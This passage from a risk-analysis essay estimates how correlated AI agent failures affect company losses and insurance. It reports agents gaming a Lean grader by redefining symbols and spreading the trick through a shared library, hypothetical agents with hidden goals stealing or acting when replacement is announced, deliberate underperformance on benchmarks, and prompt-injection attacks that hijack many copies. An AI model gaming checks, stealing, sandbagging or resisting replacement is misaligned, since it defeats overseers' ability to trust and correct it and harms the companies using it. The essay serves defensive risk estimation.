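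Correlation usually comes from a shared cause, such as a weakness that attackers have discovered or a hidden goal. Suppose the cause is present in a given year with probability *c*. If it is present, each copy has an independent chance *a* of doing harm, and if it is absent, no copy does any. Then *p* = *c* × *a*, and ρ = (*a* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*), which is close to *a* when *p* is small. The expected count is 1 in every row of this table:

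| Chance that the shared cause is present | Chance that each copy then does harm | ρ | Variance | Chance of 10 or more events | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 11 | 1.1% | 0.01 | 11 | 6% | effectively 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The probability of ten or more events is highest when the correlation is weak but not zero. A stronger correlation makes bad years rarer but much worse.

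The correlation alone doesn't determine the chance of a disaster. Suppose ρ is again 0.01, but the correlation now comes from a 1% chance that all the copies share one outcome. The variance is still about 11, but the chance of ten or more events falls from 6% to about 1 in 100,000, and if there are that many, there will almost certainly be 1,000. Anyone estimating losses therefore needs to know what causes the correlation as well as how strong it is.

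Real data show the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the set. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted 2.6%. Seventeen is a small number, but a harder set of maths problems gave a similar result. A company that measures only how often two agents fail together may therefore underestimate the chance that all its agents fail together.

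### Copies that an outsider hijacks

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a planted instruction that works on one will often work on others. The copies may also read the same source. If 1,000 agents consult one web page and someone plants an instruction there that works half the time, about 500 of them will follow it. If each agent reads only its own mailbox, the attacker has to reach each one separately.

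If an attack has already worked once on a model, half is a reasonable estimate of the share of copies it will hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Of those rerun on the Claude or GPT model they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. So copies that read the same text don't all get hijacked, but enough of them might to cause a very large loss.

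Using several different models would protect a company from some attacks. None of the rerun attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Contestants could adapt a successful attack for another model, which may have inflated these figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts, also found that models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses.

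Mixing models can also raise the expected loss. Overall, the rerun attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B. A company that replaced half of its Opus agents with Qwen agents would reduce the correlation but raise the attacks' average success rate to about 28%. Mixing makes sense only if both models are hard to hijack. It may be cheaper to limit how many agents read the same outside source, or to let a few agents read new material before the rest.

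### Copies that share a hidden goal

Separate mailboxes don't make losses less correlated if the copies share a hidden goal, because the common cause is in the model. In the table, *c* is then the probability that the model has the goal, and *a* is the probability that a copy with the goal acts on it during the year. The copies' acts are strongly correlated only if *a* is large.

Whether copies of a model steal at the same time depends on what they are waiting for. If each one waits for a rare opportunity in its own job, many may never find one, and the thefts will happen on different days. If they all wait for the same public signal, such as news that the developer is about to replace the model, they could act at the same time without communicating.

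Copies that do communicate could also cause larger losses. If a company requires two agents to approve any payment above $100,000, two disloyal copies with the same goal can make a payment that neither could make alone. The number of harmful events might stay the same while the loss from each rises, so multiplying that number by the loss from a single agent would give too low an estimate.

Evidence is mixed on how well current agents would coordinate. Anthropic writes that agents work well together when one treats another as a tool, but still struggle as long-lived peers. Yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without being asked. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction was part of the cause, because it taught them to defer to other agents.

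Anderson also points out that copies can turn harmful together without a lasting goal, which matters more for estimating losses. Misconduct can spread from one agent to another, or something in a shared environment, such as a common codebase, can trigger it in all of them. Anderson considers this less dangerous than agents conspiring, but thinks developers underestimate it. If Anderson is right, strong evidence that a model has no hidden goal would still leave a risk of correlated losses. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that whatever affects the agents is less likely to affect the monitor.

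It isn't clear how strongly misconduct spreads. The OpenAI agents probably had to be looking for ways to cheat before they could find the message board, as Anderson acknowledges, so the board may have attracted agents that were already misbehaving.

### One exploit among 100 agents

A 2026 Google DeepMind case study more clearly shows misconduct spreading within a group. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers studied how 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, would collaborate when asked to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Each agent had its own persona and workspace, and all could use a message board, direct messages and a shared library. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned them that the system would detect it.

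In just under an hour, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the automatic grader accepted this. The system added every accepted proof to the library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Nine of the agents cheated without much hesitation, and another five did so after first refusing. One of them had seen others go unpunished and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Twenty-four objected, for example by auditing the library, warning the others or refusing to take part. One confirmed that the trick worked, reported it and left. The other 62 never noticed.

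Some copies of the same model therefore cheated while others blew the whistle. The 14% figure is a poor guide to how many agents would cheat if they knew how, because only 38 of the 100 noticed the trick. Of those 38, 14 cheated, or 37%. We don't know what the other 62 would have done if they had noticed it.

It is also a poor guide to the loss. Each problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof, so 14 agents were enough to take every remaining problem. A company could lose everything in a shared account the same way, even if most of its agents behaved well. The 24 objectors complained to the organisers, but nobody was reading the complaints during the run. If someone had been, the company could have stopped the run with some problems still unsolved.

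The behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. The agents were trying to score well on their assigned task, so it isn't evidence of a hidden goal. Their misconduct was correlated because of the library. Without it, each agent would have had to discover the flaw itself or learn of it directly from another.

### Why the same weights don't always produce the same acts

Copies behave differently partly because their instructions, tools and tasks differ. They also differ by chance, because a language model usually picks each word with some randomness, and a small early difference can lead to a different action later.

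Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency between runs. They ran models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini on the same questions and coding tasks, usually at least 30 times each. They split the errors into bias, where the model keeps making the same mistake, and variance, where its answers differ from run to run. Variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

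If harmful acts are similarly inconsistent, *a* is well below 1, and a hidden goal would lead to fewer simultaneous losses than we would expect from the shared weights. This evidence of inconsistency is the best support for that view, but it comes mostly from tasks with a known right answer. A model may give varying answers to a hard science question because it doesn't know the answer. It might be much more consistent in pursuing a goal it knows how to achieve.

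Inconsistency also matters less over a long period. Suppose a model with a hidden goal acts on it in a random 1% of sessions. On any one day, nearly all its copies will behave well. But a copy that runs 1,000 sessions in a year has a 99.996% chance of acting at least once, so by the end of the year almost every copy will have done harm. The randomness spreads the losses over time, which gives the company a chance to notice the first few and stop the rest, but it does little to reduce the total if nobody notices.

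### Errors that copies and different models share

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured the correlation of ordinary errors directly in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They had pairs of agents carry out 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents ran the same small model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, and the correlation was 0.92. The handover may explain some of this, since bad work from one agent makes the next agent's job harder. But in a set-up with three agents, two that ran the same model both failed on about 83% of the tasks where at least one of them failed.

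Giving the second agent a different model reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Choosing a model from a different company did not reliably reduce it further. The correlation can't simply be assumed to hold for rare harmful acts, because the small model failed more than a third of its tasks.

Copies of a better model make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors seem to be common to all the copies. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model infer what a teammate was trying to do. With GPT-5.4-mini, a copy was wrong 32% of the time, and all three were wrong 16% of the time. With Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 11% and 9%, so when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about 80% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong only 0.15% of the time.

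The pattern extends to models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models that had nothing obvious in common. These models are now old, but newer results for copies of one model suggest that the problem persists.

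These studies show that an estimator shouldn't assume two models are independent just because different companies made them. However, none of the studies measured hidden goals. Two models might both misread a question because they learned from similar text, but training wouldn't necessarily give them the same goal.

Shared errors also limit what a company gains by having copies check each other. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) splits each agent's failures into a part with a shared cause, which makes every copy fail at once, and an independent part. Suppose three agents vote on each decision, and each is wrong 1% of the time. The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 0.51% of the time if half of each agent's errors have a shared cause. In the second case, adding two agents only halves the error rate. If the model has a hidden goal, nearly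 all of the relevant failures would have a shared cause, so a vote among copies would prevent almost none of them.

### What correlation does to insurance

An insurer can promise to pay large losses because it has many clients and expects few of them to claim in the same year. Suppose it has 1,000 clients, each with a 0.1% chance a year of losing $10 million. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $50 million will fall short about once every 1,700 years.

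If all the clients run the same model, and the only risk is a hidden goal that would make every client's agents steal, the same reserve is too small in one year in 1,000. In that year, the claims come to $10 billion, and the insurer can pay half a cent of each dollar claimed. The expected claims are the same in both cases, so a premium based only on the average would also be the same.

Taking on more clients barely reduces the risk per client when losses are correlated. With independent losses, going from 1,000 clients to 100,000 cuts the standard deviation of the yearly loss per client from about $10,000 to $1,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it stays at about $100,000 however many clients the insurer adds. To reduce the risk, the insurer has to find clients who use different models or limit what it pays for any one event. If the 1,000 clients were split equally among four models with independent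 risks, the insurer would face a 0.4% chance of losing $2.5 billion instead of a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion.

Insurers face similar problems with hurricanes, but a hurricane hits one region. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a warning from Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once. Such losses can be large. In November 2025, an outage at a major technology provider cost businesses an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. If a model flaw led to stolen money or corrupted records, the damage could take longer to repair than an outage.

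### How insurers changed their policies

Cyber insurance usually requires a security event, such as someone gaining unauthorised access. Insurers are now deciding whether an AI agent can count as the attacker. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, an August 2026 Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their policy wording. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, said some losses from agents would clearly be covered, but cases with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials would be harder.

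This line roughly follows the difference between the two kinds of agent. A hijacked agent acts for an outsider, so the loss resembles the attacks that these policies already cover. An agent with its own goals may use only the access its operator gave it. A policy could therefore cover a company's loss when a stranger tricks its payment agent into sending money abroad, but not clearly cover the loss when the agent does so unprompted.

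The gap also affects overeager actions. Kenneally (2025), in *Artificial Insurance*, compared seven types of insurance policy with 15 AI risks and judged that policies rarely cover an AI's independent actions unless there was also a security failure. Kenneally's examples include a Replit coding agent that destroyed a customer's database in 2025. The assessment relies on expert judgement because there were too few claims to study.

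Claims Journal reports that most insurers are clarifying their existing cover instead of removing it. QBE says its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, and it has added protection for some AI risks. Beazley says it is developing new cover. MSIG's head of cyber for North America said insurers would need to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI problems, such as a model that performs worse than promised.

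Some insurers, however, are discussing exclusions for events in which a single model or platform causes losses at many organisations, and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed. Both exclusions could apply to losses from an agent with its own goals, since a hidden goal would be present in every company's copy of the model, and a developer might find no malfunction.

Other kinds of insurance have changed more. Since January 2026, a standard US form has let insurers exclude some injury and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). Some insurers, such as CFC, have instead explicitly added AI cover to several of their policies. Rosanes also cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that their policies neither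 include nor exclude it. The estimate comes from AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents and so benefits if buyers doubt their existing cover.

Insurers have little evidence for setting a price. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, surveyed its members in 2025 because it had no claims data. They thought an AI malfunction could plausibly shut down a client's systems, and on average they expected the loss to be minor. But the survey covered the size of individual losses, so it doesn't show how much insurers would pay if a thousand clients had the same malfunction on the same day.

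For such events, the abstract of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from AIUC and GovAI, proposes that developers could insure one another through a mutual fund, investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, and governments could cover losses beyond a certain size. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also recommends a government backstop, modelled on the US scheme for nuclear accidents. A mutual fund on its own would probably be the weakest of these options, because it would have only a few leading developers as members and losses from one bad model could exhaust it.

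A company can't buy any of this protection yet, so it should check whether its policy excludes events that affect many organisations. If it does, the policy may still pay for an isolated hijacking, but the company should assume it will itself bear the loss from a hidden goal in a popular model.

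## Both estimates worked out for one company

If a company itself has to bear the loss from an agent's hidden goal, it needs a rough estimate of how large that loss could be. It has no hostile texts to count, so it has to predict what the agent would choose to do. Adversarial risk analysis is a way to make that prediction when the company doesn't know what the agent wants or believes.

### How adversarial risk analysis works

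Game theory often assumes that each side knows a lot about the other, for example that both start from the same probabilities. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) points out that this rarely holds in security, where adversaries hide information and even spread false information. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption and supports only the defender's decision. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe how the analyst puts probabilities on the opponent's aims, abilities, beliefs and way of reasoning, and then solves the problem from the opponent's point of view.

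Suppose a company wants to know what its payment agent would do if it had a hidden goal of collecting money. With invented figures, the method goes like this:

1. List the agent's options. It could steal $10,000, which it is sure nobody would notice, or $1 million, which somebody might.
2. Describe the uncertainty about its beliefs and aims. The agent might put its chance of getting caught on the large theft anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. If someone catches it, it gets no money and the company shuts it down. It might value staying in use at nothing, $1 million or $9 million, also with equal probability.
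3. Draw one belief and one aim at random, and find the agent's best option. If the draw is a 30% chance of getting caught and a value of $1 million, the large theft is worth 0.7 × $1 million − 0.3 × $1 million = $400,000 to the agent, so it chooses the large theft.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count the choices. The large theft is the best option in about 53% of draws, so the company uses 53% as its probability.

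The company then repeats the exercise for each defence it is considering, because the probability of each attack changes with the defence. Suppose a second approval for large payments would make the agent estimate its chance of getting caught at between 50% and 100%. The large theft is then the best option in only 33% of draws, and in all of those the agent doesn't mind being shut down.

### A model of a hostile insider

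*Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applies the method to a hostile employee. The organisation first chooses a defence. The insider sees it and chooses an attack. The organisation then responds, knowing whether the attack succeeded and whether it has identified the insider. An unidentified insider could attack again. The organisation finds the best first defence by working backwards from its best response to each outcome.

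In Joshi and colleagues' example, an organisation that holds sensitive data chooses between software that detects unusual activity, security measures with staff training, and random audits. The insider chooses a small, medium or large attack. The researchers first guess the probability of each attack directly, then model the insider's choice with 1,000 random draws. The scores below combine the cost of the defence with the expected outcome, and higher scores are better.

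| Defence | Large attack, guessed | Score | Large attack, modelled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 5% | −9.9 | 84% | 8.8 |
| Security and training | 20% | −7.6 | 31% | −10.7 |
| Random audits | 10% | −56.8 | 70% | −48.2 |

The organisation should choose security and training if it uses the guessed probabilities, but anomaly detection if it uses the modelled ones. The modelled insider can also be wrong about the defences. The organisation thinks a small attack would succeed 30% of the time against security and training, but assumes the insider expects it to succeed about 90% of the time.

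Strangely, though, the rise from 5% to 84% happens because the modelled insider prefers the large attack mainly for its high chance of failure. The insider expects the organisation to upgrade its defences after a successful attack but usually not after a failed one, and the inputs make avoiding an upgrade matter more to the insider than success. With anomaly detection in place, the inputs imply that a failed large attack is worth about 80 points to the insider and a successful one about −50. Joshi and colleagues meant to describe an insider who wants to succeed, and each of their inputs looks reasonable on its own.

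The organisation's score also falls by the same amount whether a successful attack is large or small, so the organisation benefits when the insider chooses a large attack that is likely to fail. Anyone using the model to estimate losses would have to add the cost of each size of attack.

A second version of the model includes workplace culture, since staff who trust their employer may report a colleague before an attack begins. In this version, security and training ranks first with either set of attack probabilities. Joshi and colleagues also combine the two versions, weighting the first 30% and the second 70%, and again choose security and training. But some of their scores for the second version don't follow from their inputs, and recalculating them puts anomaly detection narrowly ahead.

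### What the method would need for AI agents

To model three attacks against three defences, the organisation in the example had to supply 99 probability distributions for the insider's aims and beliefs. Someone who has investigated human insiders could make informed guesses about many of these distributions, but nobody has comparable experience of AI agents with hidden goals. We don't know what range of aims training might produce, how such an agent would estimate its chances of being caught, or how much it would care about being caught.

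The example also assumes that the hostile insider exists, because the insider's only options are three sizes of attack. Likewise, the 53% for the payment agent applies only if the agent has the hidden goal. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't supply the probability that it does.

Some researchers are trying to measure models' motives. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) splits the risk into misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring. It looks for five kinds of motive: curiosity beyond what the model is authorised to explore, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI interests, and seeking approval at the expense of truth. Scores for these could replace some of the guesses about a model's aims. They would be least reliable in the case the company most needs to know about, a model that hides its aims in tests.

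Even with better data, the company would need to know how much its answer depends on each input, as an example in Joshi and colleagues' 2019 paper shows. They wrote that a way of checking this was necessary but that nobody had developed one.

### SaferAI's six steps

The best-developed alternative for AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues designed it mainly around people who use AI to commit cybercrime, and describe it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. They first estimate these numbers for attackers without AI. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, such as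 benchmark scores, and ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model with a given score. Finally, they draw values at random from the experts' ranges and combine them into a distribution of yearly damage.

Experts in cybercrime know enough to notice bad inputs. As a check, the researchers falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity reviewer, who objected to all three. The test was small, but nobody could run even a small test like this on the probability of a hidden goal, because no reviewer knows what the figure should be.

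The method treats many, but not all, of its parameters as independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, asks experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. But the method doesn't link the number of attackers to their overall chance of success, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more attackers. They say they left out this link for computational reasons, choosing not to build a network in which every number depends on all the others.

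Data is also scarce. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which several of the SaferAI researchers co-wrote, that five parameters have 10 possible pairwise links and ten have 45. The estimates of these links may be so uncertain that adding them doesn't improve the model. Even so, the paper calls the assumption of independence "rarely justified". Ignoring the links can make an estimate too low, as it did for the first group of servers in the earlier example.

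For hijacking, a company can reduce this problem by counting attempts and successes on its own systems. For an agent with its own goals, the link is central, because the agent decides whether to act partly by judging its chance of success. SaferAI's third step doesn't apply to such an agent either. Murray and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no real baseline, since the risk can't exist without the AI.

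The estimates also depend on benchmark scores, so a model that deliberately does badly in tests would make them too low in every scenario at once. Tests can also miss a model's abilities because the testers didn't try hard enough. Murray and colleagues expect that if risk models included the chance of tests missing abilities for either reason, it would outweigh every other parameter. SaferAI's method is therefore a reasonable choice for hijacking. Adversarial risk analysis is better suited to an agent with its own goals, but for now most of its inputs would be guesses.

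### Two estimates of $400,000

All the figures in this comparison are invented. Take the earlier hijacking estimate of $400,000 a year, which comes from an average of 20 successful hijackings at $20,000 each. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the company's model has a hidden goal and, if it does, an 80% chance that it causes a $50 million loss that year:

*1% × 80% × $50,000,000 = $400,000*

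This comparison assumes that every hijacking costs exactly $20,000 and that hijackings happen independently at a steady average rate, so their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution. The two risks then have the same average yearly loss but differ in almost every other way.

| | Hijacking | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Standard deviation | about $89,000 | about $4.5 million |
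| Chance of a year with no loss | 2 in a billion | 99.2% |
| 99th percentile | $620,000 | $0 |
| 99.9th percentile | $700,000 | $50 million |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | about $660,000 | $40 million |

The 99th percentile is the amount that losses don't exceed in 99 years out of 100. It is zero for the hidden goal because the chance of any loss is only 0.8%. A company that set its reserves by this measure would put aside $620,000 for hijacking and nothing for the hidden goal. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is a better guide because it includes the $50 million loss.

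The 99th percentile can also jump. If the probability of a hidden goal were 1.3% instead of 1%, the chance of a loss would pass 1% and the 99th percentile would go from zero to $50 million. Spreading the risk can have a similar effect. Suppose the company ran half its agents on a second model, and each model had a separate 1% chance of a hidden goal and could cause a loss of $25 million. The chance of some loss would nearly double, so the 99th percentile would rise from zero to $25 million, even though the expected loss would stay the same and a typical loss would be half as large.

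Real hijacking losses would vary more than those in the table. If one hijacking in 100 costs $1 million and the rest cost $10,000, as in the earlier split, the standard deviation rises to about $450,000 and the 99th percentile to about $2.2 million. A loss of $2.2 million would hurt the company, but it is a small fraction of $50 million.

### Changing the inputs

The expected loss from a hidden goal is proportional to the probability that the goal exists:

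| Probability of a hidden goal | Chance of a loss this year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | $40,000 |
| 1% | 0.8% | $400,000 |
| 10% | 8% | $4 million |

The hijacking estimate also ranges widely, from $200,000 to $3.6 million across the success rates considered earlier, but a company can narrow it by testing its own agents. The company has no similar test for choosing between 0.1% and 10% as the probability of a hidden goal.

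If an estimator can't decide between several probabilities, using the middle one gives too low an expected loss. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% seem equally plausible, the average probability is 3.7% and the expected loss is $1.48 million. An estimate of "about 1%, give or take a factor of ten" may therefore imply an expected loss well above the $400,000 calculated from 1% alone.

If the probability of a hidden goal is 1%, the chance that the agent acts on it is 20%, and the loss would be $5 million, the expected loss is only $10,000. The other two inputs are uncertain as well. Taking the lowest value of all three gives $1,000, and taking the highest gives $4 million. The size of the loss is probably the easiest to narrow down, because it depends on permissions that the company can check.

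### Which defences lower which estimate

Two companies with the same total of $800,000 could need quite different defences, depending on which risk most of it comes from. This table shows how some changes would affect each estimate in the example:

| Change | Hijacking | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| A filter halves the success rate of planted text | $200,000 | $400,000 |
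| The model passes an audit that would catch 80% of models with a hidden goal | $400,000 | about $80,000 |
| A fixed limit stops the agents from causing more than $5 million of losses in a year | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Narrower permissions and separate backups halve every loss | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The filter doesn't protect against a hidden goal, because an agent with one can cause harm without a planted instruction. Passing the audit is evidence that the model has no hidden goal, though the audit doesn't make the model safer. The table assumes that harmless models always pass. The $5 million limit doesn't change the hijacking estimate, because hijacking losses are always far below it.

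A limit like this is hard to build because it has to cover every route to a large loss, and the agent must not be able to change it. An agent that can't make big payments might still sell data or corrupt records. But the limit's benefit doesn't depend on catching the agent in time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, assume that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible act, and show that monitoring then can't replace prevention. In their model, better detection can push an attacker towards acts that nobody can reverse. This result depends on their assumption. If a bank can recall a payment for a day, monitoring can still help during that day.

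Other industries also use firm limits for the worst outcomes. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks. They doubt that developers can yet give such guarantees about how an AI model will behave. But a company can put a firm limit on what the model is able to do.

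### What a year without losses shows

If the hijacking estimate were right, the company would have only a 2-in-a-billion chance of a year with no hijackings. So a year without any would show that the estimate was far too high, assuming the company would have noticed a hijacking. By the rule of three, the company could then be 95% confident that the true average was below about three hijackings, or $60,000 in losses, a year.

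The company should expect a year with no loss from a hidden goal, since the estimate puts the chance of such a year at 99.2%. By Bayes' rule, that year would still lower the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to about 0.2%, if 80% of models with such a goal would have acted by then. But the 80% is a guess. If a patient agent had a 5% chance of acting in its first year, the probability would fall only to 0.95%.

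The quiet year also doesn't settle a disagreement about the starting probability. Someone who started at 0.1% would now estimate 0.02%, and someone who started at 10% would estimate 2.2%, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of about 100. By contrast, a single year's count could settle a disagreement between someone who expected 10 hijackings and someone who expected 180. When the developer replaces the model, the company has to estimate the probability of a hidden goal again, but much of what it has learned about how often its agents meet hostile text still applies.

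Other companies' experience can help show whether the model has a hidden goal, because every copy would share it. Suppose 100 companies use the same model and, if it has a hidden goal, each has an independent 5% chance of a loss in a year. The chance that none of them has a loss would then be about 0.6%, so a year without losses would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 1% to about 0.006%. This works only if the companies notice and report their losses. If all the copies would act only on the same signal, 100 companies provide little more evidence than one.

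### Is a guessed probability better than none?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of human extinction from AI turn speculation into what they call "pseudo-quantification". Their objection also applies to hidden goals. An insurer can estimate the chance of a burglary from thousands of past burglaries, but nobody has a comparable record of models with and without hidden goals. Multiplying a guess of 1% by $50 million gives $500,000, which looks as reliable as a figure based on counted attacks.

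Even people who favour putting numbers on AI risk accept much of this. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop worried that adding detail to a model when the data are poor would create a false sense of accuracy. They also note that analysts can check a flood model against flood records but have no comparable records for the catastrophic AI events they hope to prevent.

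In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal raises a related objection, that data on deaths from AI so far would describe current systems, while people worry about future ones. This objection is weaker for a company estimating next year's losses, because the company is mostly concerned with models that already exist or soon will.

The main reply is that leaving a risk out of the total has the same effect as setting it to zero. If the true probability of a hidden goal is 0.1%, a company that counts only hijacking understates its total expected loss by 9%. If the probability is 10%, it understates the total by 91%. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman answers Narayanan and Kapoor directly and defends using probabilities for such events, including in policy.

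A company could avoid the problem by writing "not estimated" and limiting its agents' permissions anyway. That is sensible when the limits are cheap. But when managers compare the cost of a safeguard with the losses it prevents, they tend to treat "not estimated" as zero. The $5 million limit doesn't lower the hijacking estimate, so it would look like a waste of money.

The company can often make the decision without settling on a probability. Suppose the limit costs $20,000 a year. If the model has a hidden goal, the limit saves $45 million with a probability of 80%, or $36 million on average. It is therefore worth buying if the probability of a hidden goal is above

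*$20,000 ÷ $36,000,000 ≈ 0.06%*

Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both buy the protection. If it cost $2 million a year, it would be worth buying only if the probability were above 5.6%, so only the second person should buy it. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two risk models can give very different figures for the damage and still point to the same safeguards as most worthwhile.

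This calculation doesn't help an insurer set a premium or a company decide how much to keep in reserve, because both need an actual probability. The objection is strongest there, since a tenfold error in the probability becomes a tenfold error in the expected loss. But a probability of zero is also a guess, and the clean test records and quiet years described so far don't justify it. The company should at least report the two estimates separately and give the one for the hidden goal as a range. If it reports only the $800,000 total, its managers can't tell that half of the figure could be ten times too high or too low.
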